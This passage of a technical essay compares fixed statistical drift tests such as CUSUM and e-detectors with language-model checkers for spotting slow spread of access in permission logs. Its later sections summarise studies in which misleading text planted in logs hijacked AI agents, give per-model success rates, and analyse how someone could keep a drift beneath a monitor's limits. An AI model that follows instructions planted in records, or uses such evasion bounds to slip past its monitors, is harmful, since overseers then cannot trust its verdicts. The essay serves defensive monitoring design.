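A fixed baseline avoids this problem only if the baseline period was normal. Suppose the first 30 days include one day with 400 grants, when the company set up a new office. That day raises the estimated mean to 110 and the estimated standard deviation to about 55. With the slack set at half a standard deviation, as before, the sum starts to build only when the count passes about 137. With the drift in the example, that happens around day 105 instead of day 41. Using the median and the typical distance from it, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues do, would almost remove the effect of that day.

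The median doesn't help if the decline is already under way throughout the baseline period. Şenol ran into this problem when he tried to detect the loss of accuracy in his 100-turn dialogues. He applied five detectors to 20-turn averages of six scores of answer quality: CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, and two from research on data streams, DDM and ADWIN. He set the thresholds so that at most 5% of the dialogues whose questions did not get harder raised an alarm. He counted an alarm as a detection if it came within 33 turns of a planned change in difficulty.

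When the prompt included the full conversation, however, the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour also contained the collapse. With accuracy as the score, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% limit. With the other scores, the detectors found at most 11% of the planned changes. The monitor also had to fill its first window and then skip 20 values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34.

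An operator usually doesn't know the right answers, so scores that don't need them would be more useful. These scores gave little warning. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages changed as follows:

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: repeated answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: the steps of an answer do not contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
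| Stability: repeated explanations resemble each other | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed. Stability rose, so a test for falling stability would have missed the change. A two-sided test might have raised an alarm, but a reader could easily have taken the rise as good news. Either test would also have monitored the wrong stream, because a model with the wrong totals can still reason from them smoothly and repeatedly.

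When Şenol gave the models a correct summary of the state, the early collapse disappeared and the detectors did better. In a check he added after the main analysis, a CUSUM on accuracy with turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline found 13 to 15 of the 18 planned changes in each of three models. However, the thresholds came from GPT-4o-mini, and on Llama-3 70B they also produced alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues with no change. A CUSUM on coherence found only 5 to 8 of the planned changes, usually later than the CUSUM on accuracy.

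Some of the missed changes were too small to detect with the amount of data available. A single dialogue provides one right or wrong answer per turn. In Şenol's simulations, the detectors found 80% of changes within 33 turns only when accuracy dropped by about 0.5, but the planned changes lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. Pooling the answers from six dialogues at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. Random errors partly cancel when answers are pooled, so the smallest detectable drop is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dialogues.

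Pooling also worked on the real answers, where a CUSUM on groups of six dialogues found all three types of planned change in both validation models. But Şenol had only two unchanged groups per model to test for false alarms, and one of the four raised an alarm. Even no alarms in a model's two groups would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

A company could pool permission counts from several similar offices in the same way. This would help if access is spreading in all of them. If it is spreading in only one of six, pooling would hide the drift, because the drift stays the same size while the scatter of the pooled count grows to about 24 grants a day.

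Şenol's version of ADWIN had a more basic fault. It left out a term from the formula and never raised an alarm on any data. Correcting it did not change his conclusions, but a designer would not notice such an error just because the monitor stayed silent. Before relying on a test, someone should add artificial drift to old records and confirm that the alarm goes off.

### Repairs and their costs

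The simplest way to fix a moving reference is to freeze the baseline, as the CUSUM in the example does, but a frozen baseline goes out of date. If the company's staff grows by 10% and the grants grow with it, the count settles at 110 and the test raises an alarm about ten days after every reset. Someone then has to decide whether the new level is acceptable, and if they accept it too hastily, the drift becomes part of the new baseline.

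To find smaller changes, a designer can lower the slack and raise the threshold, or run tests with different slacks in parallel. All three designs below have about one false alarm in 930 days:

| Design | Average wait, rise of 2.5 | Rise of 4 | Rise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack 5, threshold 50 | 142 days | 60 days | 10 days |
| Slack 2, threshold 98 | 86 days | 42 days | 13 days |
| Both slacks, thresholds 57 and 114 | at most 109 days | at most 51 days | at most 12 days |

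The pair needs higher thresholds because each test adds its own false alarms. Running both is a reasonable compromise and adds negligible computation. On the noise-free rise of 0.5 a day, the first two designs both alarm on day 54, so the choice matters mainly for slower changes or ones that stop early.

With a *generalised likelihood-ratio test*, the designer doesn't have to pick a size of change in advance. Each day, the code tries every possible start date, finds the size of change that best fits the data since then, and keeps the combination with the highest likelihood ratio. For a lasting rise of 4, the log likelihood ratio grows by about 0.08 a day. After 120 days it is 9.6, a ratio of about 15,000. Over the same period, the expected CUSUM path with a slack of 5 stays at zero. Because the code searches over sizes as well as dates, it has more chances to find a pattern in noise, so the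 designer has to set a higher threshold.

Moushegian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection*, note that such tests have strong theoretical guarantees but need more computation than a CUSUM. The extra computation hardly matters for one daily count, since three years of data contain only about 1,100 possible start dates, but it matters more for a regulator with 200,000 series or for data with hundreds of dimensions.

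*Minimax-robust tests* are more cautious, minimising the longest detection delay over a range of baselines and a range of changes that the designer specifies. For a rise in a normal mean with a known baseline, this amounts to a CUSUM designed for the smallest rise that matters. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for failure rates.

*Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (Molloy, 2020) gives an upper limit on the delay this caution adds when false alarms are very rare. If the smallest rise that matters is 4 and the true rise is 10, detection takes at most about 56% longer than with a test designed for 10. The increase is smaller at one false alarm in 930 days, where the test with a slack of 2 takes 13 days instead of 10.

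The same approach can protect against an uncertain baseline. Moushegian and colleagues give the example of a heart monitor whose designers learned from many patients what a stable heart rate looks like. A patient with an unusual resting rate may set off early alarms, or the monitor may be slow to detect that the patient is getting worse. Molloy warns that if the baseline is badly wrong, the average detection delay can exceed the mean time to a false alarm.

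In the permission example, suppose the true baseline mean could be anywhere from 98 to 102, and the company wants to detect a rise to 110. A robust CUSUM uses 102 as its baseline and 110 as the changed level. Its slack is set so that only values above 106 raise the sum, and a threshold of about 60 keeps false alarms at least 930 days apart on average throughout the range. Detecting a jump to 110 then takes about 15 days on average instead of 10. The ordinary CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 200 days if the true mean were 102.

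A drift test can also work without a known baseline. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes one for a series of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each grant had the usual approval. After each new outcome, the code splits the history at every possible date and compares the proportions before and after using Fisher's exact test, whose probabilities do not depend on the unknown baseline proportion. With thresholds set for one false alarm in 500 observations, the actual interval was 500 to 589 for proportions between 0.1 and 0.5 under one setting. For a proportion of 0.01 it rose to 971, so the test raises fewer false alarms than intended when the outcome is rare. In simulations it performed comparably to a CUSUM that was given the proportions before and after the change.

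The usual way to handle seasons and correlated days is to forecast each count and run the CUSUM on the *residuals*, the differences between the counts and the forecasts. The forecast might account for the day of the week, the time of year and yesterday's count. In the example, 30 days contain only four or five of each weekday, so the average for a single weekday has a standard error of almost 5, about as large as the slack. Distinguishing a yearly pattern from a drift takes at least two years of records.

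Removing the correlation between days also removes part of the signal. If the forecast includes 30% of yesterday's deviation, a lasting rise of 10 appears as 10 on the first day but 7 on each later day. The false-alarm rate is correct again, but the average wait for an alarm grows from 10 days to about 18. If the code keeps refitting the forecast to recent counts, the forecast follows the drift, as the 14-day average does.

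None of these repairs would detect the drift in account A17. To detect it, the designer would have to monitor another stream or use a test that learns what to measure from the records.

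## Combining the two: tests that learn what to measure, and raw records on demand

A model that searches the permission log can find account A17, whose growing share of the grants leaves the daily total unchanged. But it will also find odd-looking patterns on days when nothing has changed, because a large log always contains a few. A compromise between fixed tests and free searching is to let a model or a learning program choose what to measure, and to use fixed arithmetic, adjusted for the chance patterns that searching turns up, to decide when to raise an alarm.

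### How searching multiplies false alarms

Suppose the checker splits the day's grants into 20 slices, such as departments or kinds of permission, and tests each slice at the 5% level. If the slices are independent, the chance that at least one of them looks unusual on a quiet day is

```
1 - 0.95^20 = 0.64
```

Repetition has the same effect. If a daily check has only a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

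```
1 - 0.99^365 = 0.97
```

A stricter limit solves the problem when the slices are fixed in advance, but a free search has no fixed list of slices to correct for. To get one false alarm in 930 days across 20 fixed slices, the designer can allow each slice one false alarm in 18,600 days. A slice then has to be about 3.9 standard deviations above its mean to raise an alarm, instead of 1.6.

Repeatedly testing the same growing body of data also causes false alarms. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for audits in which engineers choose 10 to 50 test cases as they go. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing is wrong. Someone who recomputes it after every case and stops as soon as it is low enough is certain to get a false alarm eventually, even if nothing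 is wrong. Testing at the 5% level five times, at even intervals, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

An *e-value* avoids this problem. It is a non-negative number, computed from data, that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so a large value is evidence of a change. An analyst can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and the product still averages at most 1 if the analyst chose each test before seeing its data. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however many tests the analyst runs.

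*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to let language-model agents pick their own tests. In one example, the agents tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of an immune-system protein. The first test, for physical interactions between proteins, had a p-value of 1.0, which gave a running product of 0.5. The second, for correlated activity across tissues, had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. By the fourth round the product was 30.78, above the 20 that a 5% limit requires. The agents could use earlier results to choose a test, but they had to choose the test and the dataset before looking at the data in it. The 5% limit is no longer guaranteed if a checker reads the whole log and then picks a test to run on the same records.

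### Betting on the next observation

A running product of e-values works well for a question that will be settled once. In monitoring, the change may come after months of quiet data, and by then the product may have shrunk to almost nothing. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new product at every observation and combine them, for example by adding them up. A running number M is an *e-detector* if, when nothing has changed, its average when monitoring stops is at most the average number of observations so far, under any stopping rule. If the rule is to stop when M reaches 1,000, the mean time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 observations.

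Shin and colleagues tried this on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They assumed only that no game had a margin of more than 80 points and that the average margin before the change was −1 or worse. The test, which would run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

In that example the researchers had decided to monitor the points margin. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let a program revise what it measures as the data come in. The program uses only past data to choose a *witness function*, a score that it expects to be higher after the change than before. When the next observation arrives, the program scores it and subtracts the average score over a *calibration set*, a sample of records from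 before any change. The difference is the return on a bet, and the program uses it to update a running total called the wealth:

```
r_t = f_t(X_t) - average of f_t over the calibration set
M_t = (1 + M_(t-1)) * (1 + lambda * r_t),    M_0 = 0
alarm when M_t >= 1/alpha
```

Here X_t is the new observation and f_t is the witness function. The 1 in the first bracket is a new unit of money the program stakes at each observation, and lambda is the share of the wealth it bets. The experiments used a lambda of 0.5.

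On quiet data, the new observation comes from the same distribution as the calibration records, so its return averages about zero whichever score the program chose. On average, the wealth grows only by the unit staked each time, and after t observations it averages t, as an e-detector requires. The program can therefore switch scores as often as needed, provided it chooses each score before seeing the observation. Otherwise, it could always pick a score with a positive return, and the guarantee would fail.

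The guarantee would be exact if the true average score before the change were known. A calibration set only estimates that average, so Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues prove only that the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/alpha in the limit as the set grows. This mean is also taken over possible calibration sets, so a company with an unrepresentative set could get false alarms much more often.

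A17 shows how fast the wealth can grow. Suppose the calibration set is the 1,500 or so grants from days 1 to 15, of which A17 issued 2%, and monitoring starts on day 16. The program scores each grant separately, so allowing one false alarm in 930 days means a threshold of 93,000. In the week ending on day 37, A17 issues about 40 grants, compared with 14 in a baseline week. This increase makes "A17 issued this grant" a good score to try, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

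From day 38, each grant by A17 multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and any other grant multiplies it by 0.99. With the expected counts, the wealth grows about 18-fold on day 38 and 26-fold on day 39. Even if the earlier bets had lost everything, the wealth would pass 93,000 on day 40, because the program stakes a new unit at every grant. On a typical baseline day, the same bet would shrink the existing wealth by about 17%.

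### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the witness function. One monitor learns it from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text or an image. Another learns it from a smaller set of features extracted from the embeddings.

A third monitor uses a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to propose yes-or-no questions about the records. The model first lists key phrases for each past record. Ordinary code groups the phrases into topics and finds those whose frequency has changed most. The model turns these topics into questions and answers them for each record separately, and a simple classifier combines the answers into a score. An ensemble averages the wealth of this monitor and the embedding monitor.

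| Data | What changed | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | share mentioning ambiance, from 0.52 to 0.88 | language-model questions, then the ensemble |
| Photographs of seabirds | share with a yellow bill, from 0.17 to 0.64, or with a white crown, from 0.30 to 0.95 | the ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Edits to AI-drafted clinical notes | an update to the drafting model | the ensemble and embeddings |

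On the reviews, the language model soon generated a question about ambiance, and its monitor detected the change only slightly later than one given the true difference between the embeddings before and after it. A fixed monitor was much slower, even though its designers had described the right change in words, because their description poorly matched the actual shift in the embeddings.

The clinical notes came from rheumatology appointments at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where an AI scribe drafts the notes and clinicians correct them. They covered the 60 days before and the 60 days after an update in February 2026, which reorganised and shortened the drafts, so many features changed at once. Embeddings detected this broad change faster than the language model's questions did, although the questions beat all the fixed monitors. But the hospital's AI team found the questions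 more useful for deciding what to do. One question showed that clinicians removed unneeded content from fewer drafts after the update.

The questions also cost more on long texts. A stream of up to 250 clinical notes cost a median of $13.59 in model calls, compared with $2.26 for the reviews.

The evidence on false alarms is less direct for the language-model monitor, because the researchers did not run it on quiet streams. They ran the monitors without a language model on 100 quiet streams for each setting with reviews or birds, and false alarms were no more frequent than intended. They argue that the language-model monitor has the same protection because the model only chooses the features and the rest of the calculation is the same. This argument is sound if the implementation withholds new data from the model until it has chosen the features.

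### Betting on slow drift

In these experiments, every stream switched abruptly from records collected before the change to records collected after it, and the program looked for a single date separating the two. In a slow drift, the early changed records look almost normal, so any date the program picks gives a less clear comparison. The wealth can still grow, as in the A17 example, but the experiments do not show how long that would take in practice.

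The proof for monitoring-by-betting also assumes independent observations. Permission logs can violate this assumption because one new employee may receive ten grants in a minute, and a few busy days can look like a lasting change. The general framework of Shin and colleagues doesn't need independence, but it requires a bet that is fair given everything that has happened so far. An average over old records doesn't provide such a bet when today's grants depend on yesterday's.

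Like any fixed baseline, the calibration set has to be free of drift, and it has to be large enough for what is being measured. In simulations, sets of 30 records kept the mean time to a false alarm above its target, even for a target of 10,000 observations. But 30 would be far too few for A17, because a random set of 30 baseline grants has a 55% chance of containing none by A17. The average score to subtract would then be zero, so a bet on A17 could win but never lose, and it would produce a false alarm in a little over a week of ordinary data.

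A memoryless checker also needs more stored state for betting than for a CUSUM. The store must hold the current wealth, the calibration set, the past records the program learns from, and the score chosen for the next observation. The scheduler should save that score before releasing the new data, because otherwise a checker that starts afresh could try several scores on the same records and keep the best.

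If a language model answers the questions, it must also answer them consistently over time. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues warn that a provider may replace the model without notice. Differences between the old and new models' answers could then look like a change in the records.

A monitor that scores grants one at a time can't detect a rise in their number if the mix of accounts and permissions stays the same. Detecting the original permission drift, from 100 grants a day to 115, therefore still requires a test on the daily count.

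### Rules that a model writes in advance

Before monitoring starts, a designer can also have the model analyze old records and write a detection rule as code. People can read and correct the rule, and ordinary software then runs it every day, so the same data always give the same result.

*ARGOS* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for cloud computing at Microsoft. One language-model agent reads labelled series and writes a Python function with comments describing normal and abnormal behaviour. Another agent fixes code that fails to run. A third compares the new function with the previous version on validation data and revises it if it is less accurate. The system writes five candidates at a time and develops the best one further.

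The repeated checking was essential, because when a model wrote rules for a public set of service metrics without it, the working rules had an average F1 of 0.129, while the best neural network scored 0.819. Even the finished rules did worse than the existing detector on some metrics, and on one the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Gu and colleagues therefore combined the rules with the detector. One set of rules, learned from anomalies the detector missed, can add alarms, and another, learned from its false alarms, can remove them.

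| Data | Best existing detector, F1 | ARGOS with that kind of detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public service metrics (KPI) | 0.819 | 0.897 |
| Yahoo series | 0.773 | 0.810 |
| Microsoft's AI training platform | 0.724 | 0.929 |

The combination scored at least as well as the existing detector alone on every metric. However, the ARGOS figures are the best of five training attempts, so a company that trains its rules once should expect somewhat lower scores. Training cost under $10 in model calls for all three datasets.

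*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes a similar system that Amazon uses to monitor weekly stock figures for individual products. Language models from several providers first label charts as normal or anomalous, with an explanation of what matters to the business. The system keeps a label only if all the models assign it, and people review samples and refine the instructions. A model then writes rules from the labelled data and improves them based on their errors.

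On 10,000 products, the finished rules scored an F1 of 92.0% and took 4.3 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4, working directly from the charts, scored 96.0% but took about five hours. An older Amazon method, designed for whole product categories, scored 81.9%. Amazon now uses the rules in production. Language models also supplied the labels for this test, so the scores mostly measure agreement with such models. The test included only cases where the models agreed on the label, which probably removed many of the hardest ones.

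A finished rule is also fast enough to run over thousands of quiet series in seconds, so a designer can measure how often it raises a false alarm, provided the model did not see those series when it wrote the rule. Neither study reports a mean time to a false alarm.

A model-written rule can also have the same faults as a human-written one. One rule in *ARGOS* raises an alarm when the average over a short recent window differs from the average over a longer one by more than 20%. With windows of 7 and 30 days, the two averages would differ by only about 6 grants during the permission drift. The rule has the same weakness as a moving baseline and would almost never detect the drift.

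### A layered routine

A company could combine these methods by giving the checker different inputs on different days. The routine below treats anything the checker finds in a free search as a suspicion. To turn a suspicion into an alarm, the checker first registers a test by storing its exact rule and start date. Fixed code then runs the test only on later data.

| When | What happens | Support |
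|---|---|---|
| Every run | fixed code updates all registered tests | run-length theory and long use in industry and hospitals |
| After an alarm | the checker gets the test record and can query the raw log | fault-diagnosis benchmarks, which mostly cover sudden failures |
| When all tests are silent | the checker reads a random sample of raw records | design argument only |
| After a suspicion | the checker registers a new test | theory of e-values, and betting experiments with sudden changes |

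None of the studies discussed here tests the whole routine. England's hospital regulator came closest to the first two steps, using staff instead of a model to investigate each alert. The ensemble of Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues ranked first or second in every experiment, which supports combining different monitors. No comparable evidence shows whether a model reading random samples would notice a slow drift, or how often it would register a useless test.

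Each registered test uses up part of the allowance for false alarms. Suppose the CUSUM raises one false alarm in 930 days, and the checker adds a test that alarms when a particular account issues nine or more grants in a day. If the account normally issues two, the new test raises a false alarm about once in 4,200 days, and the two together raise one in about 760. With 20 such tests, the average time between false alarms falls to about 170 days, so someone has to remove old tests or make all the limits stricter.

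Another solution is to average the tests. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors, with weights fixed in advance, is itself an e-detector, so the false-alarm guarantee stays the same however many tests go into it. But averaging delays detection. If only one of 20 equally weighted tests responds to the change, its wealth has to grow 20 times as large as it would alone. By Lorden's formula, this adds about six days for a sudden shift of one standard deviation. A designer can reserve some of the weight for tests that the checker will add later. But according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a mixture needs enough component tests to cover the changes that might occur.

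### Both drifts under the routine

In the original example, where the total rises by 0.5 a day, the CUSUM passes its threshold on day 54 if every count equals its expected value. Until then the random samples probably look normal, because the mix of grants has not changed. After the alarm, the checker queries the log by account, permission and resource to find a cause.

This search can mislead even though the alarm is sound. If the rise is spread evenly over 50 accounts, each issues only about 1.5 more grants than its usual 14 in the week ending on day 54, which is much less than the ordinary weekly scatter of 3.7. But if the checker tests every account at the 5% level, it has more than a 90% chance of finding at least one that looks unusual, and it may blame that account for the whole rise.

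To avoid this, the checker can write down an explanation and test it on later records, as Huang and colleagues' agents do with their hypotheses. If hiring is the cause, most of the roughly 98 extra grants expected between days 55 and 61 should go to accounts created since the rise began, rather than to long-standing accounts.

In the version with A17, the CUSUM has nothing to detect. Suppose the checker reads 50 random grants on each day without an alarm. A company this small could have the checker read all 100, but 50 records from a much larger log would give about as much evidence of a change in A17's share. In a baseline sample, each account has one grant on average, and some account would have eight or more by chance about once in 3,000 days.

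By day 45, A17 issues 16% of the grants, so about eight of the 50 sampled grants come from that account. There is a more than 90% chance that at least one sample has contained eight or more of its grants by then. If the checker first notices A17 on day 45, it registers the test for nine or more grants in a day, starting on day 46. A17's expected count that day is about 17, so the test has about a 99% chance of raising an alarm. Waiting for new data has delayed the alarm by one day. The checker can then query the raw log, where it finds that most of A17's recent grants are rights to export data, and ask who approved them.

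These figures assume that the model counts the accounts in each sample correctly and follows up on A17's share. A run of clean samples also proves little. If a drift affects only one grant in a thousand, about 95% of samples of 50 will contain no trace of it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues make the same point about audits, arguing that passing a set of targeted tests shows a system has no faults only if the auditor's method would eventually find any fault that exists.

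## Which input is harder to manipulate

The tests and searches described so far assume that nobody is trying to hide the drift. But a slow spread of access may benefit someone, such as a manager who wants to avoid a review or an intruder who is collecting access rights. They could try to influence the checker's verdict at several points, and precomputed statistics and raw history have different weaknesses.

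| What someone could influence | More exposed input | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Which grants occur, and when | the statistic if the total stays level, raw history if it creeps up | tests on several streams, plus random inspection |
| Text inside the records | raw history | labels in place of free text |
| The baseline | the statistic | a frozen copy that one person cannot change alone |
| Code, settings and instructions | both, but changes to a fixed test are easier to find | independent recalculation |
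| The log store | both equally | hashes held elsewhere, and a second source for the counts |

### What a silent CUSUM certifies

If a CUSUM has raised no alarm, the recorded count can have risen only by a limited amount. Because the sum never falls below zero, each day's sum is at least the previous sum plus the day's deviation minus the slack:

```
S_t >= S_(t-1) + (x_t - mean) - k
```

Call the recorded total minus n times the baseline mean the excess. Adding up the inequality over n days gives

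```
S_n >= S_0 + excess - k*n
```

With no alarm, S_n is at most h, and S_0 is at least zero, so

```
excess <= k*n + h
```

With a slack of 5 and a threshold of 50, any 30 consecutive days without an alarm can include at most 5 × 30 + 50 = 200 grants, or about 6.7 a day. The derivation doesn't assume that the counts are normally distributed or independent, or that the people behind them are honest. Network engineers use the same arithmetic to limit a data sender to an agreed rate plus a fixed burst.

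| Test that has stayed silent | Largest excess in 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, limit 130 | 30 | 210 | 900 | 10,950 |
| CUSUM, slack 5, threshold 50 | 55 | 85 | 200 | 1,875 |
| CUSUM, slack 2, threshold 98 | 100 | 112 | 158 | 828 |

The single-reading check gives the tightest limit for one day, but a CUSUM is much tighter over a month. Over a year, the slack matters far more than the threshold. A designer who expects someone to try to hide a drift should therefore base the slack on how many extra grants a day the company could tolerate indefinitely.

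Engineers who protect industrial control systems calculate similar limits. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives how far false sensor readings could shift a controller's estimate without triggering a CUSUM alarm. It assumes the worst case, an attacker who knows the CUSUM's exact value just before the attack. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, describes a version with one CUSUM per sensor and a limit on how far the physical system itself could deviate.

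The limit covers only the recorded values of one stream. Grants that never reach the log don't count towards it, and account A17 can take over nearly a third of all grants without changing the total. The limit also counts all grants equally, although one grant of administrator rights may matter more than 200 routine ones. The recorded excess includes chance variation too. Over 30 days the baseline total has a standard deviation of about 55, so if ordinary requests fell 55 below the expected total, the log could contain 255 unwanted grants without passing the limit.

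Thirty clean verdicts from a model that reads raw records don't set a comparable limit on undetected drift. The designer can add artificial drifts to old logs and measure how many the model finds, but the result applies only to those drifts, not to ones that a person might choose after learning how the model searches. If the model runs its own CUSUM during the search, the limit holds only if the model uses the same settings and baseline every day, and fixed code could do that.

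### Rules that someone can anticipate

Supporters of raw history can reply that publishing a test also reveals what isn't being tested. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes the general problem. If a company investigates only events that involve its most valuable systems, an attacker can target moderately valuable ones without worrying about being noticed. The paper also points out that a low alarm threshold helps even when nobody crosses it, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to limit their activity. However, a lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

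Keeping the threshold secret achieves little for a CUSUM, because the threshold accounts for only 50 of the 1,875 grants in the yearly limit. Keeping the slack secret would hide more, but the engineers who maintain the test have to know it, and anyone who sees which rises lead to questions can estimate it. The limit of kn + h holds even if everyone knows both settings.

Running several tests together works better. The pair of CUSUMs described earlier, with slacks of 5 and 2 and higher thresholds, has about the same false-alarm rate as the single test. If neither raises an alarm, the excess is at most 174 grants over 30 days and 844 over a year. Testing more streams also reduces what can go undetected. For example, if an alarm for nine or more grants a day from any account has not gone off, no account has issued more than eight in a day, far below A17's 30. But that test adds its own false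 alarms and doesn't check combinations of account, permission and resource.

Random inspection can cover some of those combinations. Game theorists have studied it for arms control, tax audits and ticket checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party may have manipulated. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) calculates how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a longer period when the other side can see each visit. If there is one inspection for seven days, and the penalty for being caught is as large as the gain from an undiscovered violation, the formula gives an inspection probability of 1/8 for each of the first six days and 1/4 for the last.

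The inspector can publish these probabilities but must keep the outcome of each random draw secret. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to the probabilities in advance does better than one who doesn't, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains. The model assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress, which is too optimistic for slow drift, since a single day's records may look normal.

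A language model's free search is less predictable than a CUSUM, but it may still follow a pattern. The model may start with the same few queries every day, and a person with access to the same model could learn which ones. If the designer wants unpredictability, ordinary code should make the random choice. For example, it could pick one of the log's 15 possible groupings each day and have the checker compare the past week with the baseline. A given grouping would then have about an 87% chance of being picked at least once in 30 days, whereas the chance that a model's free search would cover it is unknown.

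Announcing a fixed test can also be a reasonable strategy. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) considers an inspector who announces a test and then applies it indefinitely, with later gains and losses counting for less. The inspector can then choose the test using only its average run lengths under legal and illegal behaviour. For the permission count, the designer would have to calculate the run length under illegal behaviour for both a concealed drift and a sudden jump. A company could therefore publish its CUSUMs and the probabilities of its random inspections, and keep only the results of the random draws secret.

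### Text inside the records

A daily count does not depend on the text in the records. A model that reads the records also reads account names, resource names and, in many systems, the reasons people gave for requesting access. People choose much of this text themselves, and the model may mistake some of it for an instruction or accept it as an explanation. The second risk is particularly relevant to a drift checker, because its task includes looking for harmless reasons for a rise.

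Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, found that misleading text in telemetry led AI agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, to recommend a harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. *LogJack* (2026) tested how often text in cloud logs took control of debugging agents, with 160 trials per model. The rate was 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate depended heavily on the model, although zero in 160 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Both studies tested agents that propose or run commands, so they don't show how often text would change a verdict about drift.

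The form of the checker's answer also affects how easily it can be manipulated. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, analyse synthetic security logs. Without defences, misleading text succeeded in 38% of cases on average when the model wrote a summary and 21% when it chose a label. Simple defences, such as marking log fields as untrusted and limiting the possible answers, reduced the average success rate across all tasks from 26.6% to 11.8% at best. A drift checker should therefore choose its verdict from a short list and cite the counts that support it. *LogJack* reports that scanning the incoming text failed because the format of the logs disguised the harmful parts, while checking the agents' proposed commands caught some attacks.

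Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the untrusted text before the model can read it. Before the agent goes into service, their system, AIOpsShield, sends requests containing a unique marker to the monitored application. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find which fields an outsider can fill. A language model writes a template for each type of record affected. Code then replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12" whenever the agent requests data.

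The same value gets the same label in every run, so a checker could still find that one account issued 190 grants in a week. The original text stays in the store for human investigators. Setup produced 84, 12 and 132 templates for the three test applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded, and the agents' ordinary performance did not suffer noticeably.

This defence doesn't protect fields that the setup misses, and some records have no regular structure for a template to match. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that people check the templates, since the model that writes them can make mistakes. They also designed the system to defend against outsiders with no special access. In the permission example, the person may be an employee, so the setup would have to cover internal request forms too. If an employee picks a false reason from a fixed menu, the record contains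 no suspicious text to remove.

Removing text also discards more useful information here than in fault diagnosis, where users' own words rarely help to find the cause. The stated reason for a grant may be the correct explanation. The checker can look for explanations in a source that the requester can't edit, such as the personnel department's list of new employees.

Misleading text in the raw log can also affect a checker that receives a precomputed statistic, if the checker queries the log after an alarm. But fixed code has already raised that alarm. If the company sends every alarm to a person as well as to the model, the text can distort the model's explanation but can't stop the alarm from reaching the person.

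### The baseline, the code and the settings

A CUSUM depends on a few stored numbers, so one wrong number affects every later result. If the stored baseline mean were 105 instead of 100, grants could exceed the true baseline by a total of 350 over 30 days without an alarm, instead of 200. If counts matched their expected values, the alarm for the drift in the example would come on day 64 instead of day 54.

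Freezing the baseline and recording who approved it makes it harder to manipulate. A second person should have to approve any change, and the test record should show the original mean next to the current one. If the original mean was 100 grants a day and the company later accepts 110 as normal, then 120, the record still shows the total increase of 20%. A moving baseline lacks this protection because it adjusts to the drift without anyone's approval.

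A checker that reads raw history has no stored mean for someone to alter, and it can detect that the official baseline came from an unusual month. But it has to choose a comparison period on each run, and misleading text or missing old records can affect that choice. Also giving it the frozen baseline reduces this risk.

Both inputs also depend on code. For the CUSUM, this includes the slack, the threshold, the schedule and the query that counts the grants. For a searching model, it includes the instructions, the query tool and the model version. Someone who can edit any of these could hide a drift without changing the log. For example, editing the query tool to leave out automated accounts would hide A17 from the model.

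Tampering with a fixed test is easier to detect because a second team can run the same test on the same daily counts. In the example, the test's sum on day 60 must be exactly 105, so any other result means the code, settings or data differ. Two untampered runs of a language model may examine the log differently, so a difference between them is much weaker evidence of tampering.

Separate write access protects both inputs. People who can grant permissions should not be able to edit the log, the baseline or the checker's instructions. The checker needs only read access to the log and the test results. If it could change the stored sum, misleading text in one record might lead it to erase evidence that later runs need.

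### The log store

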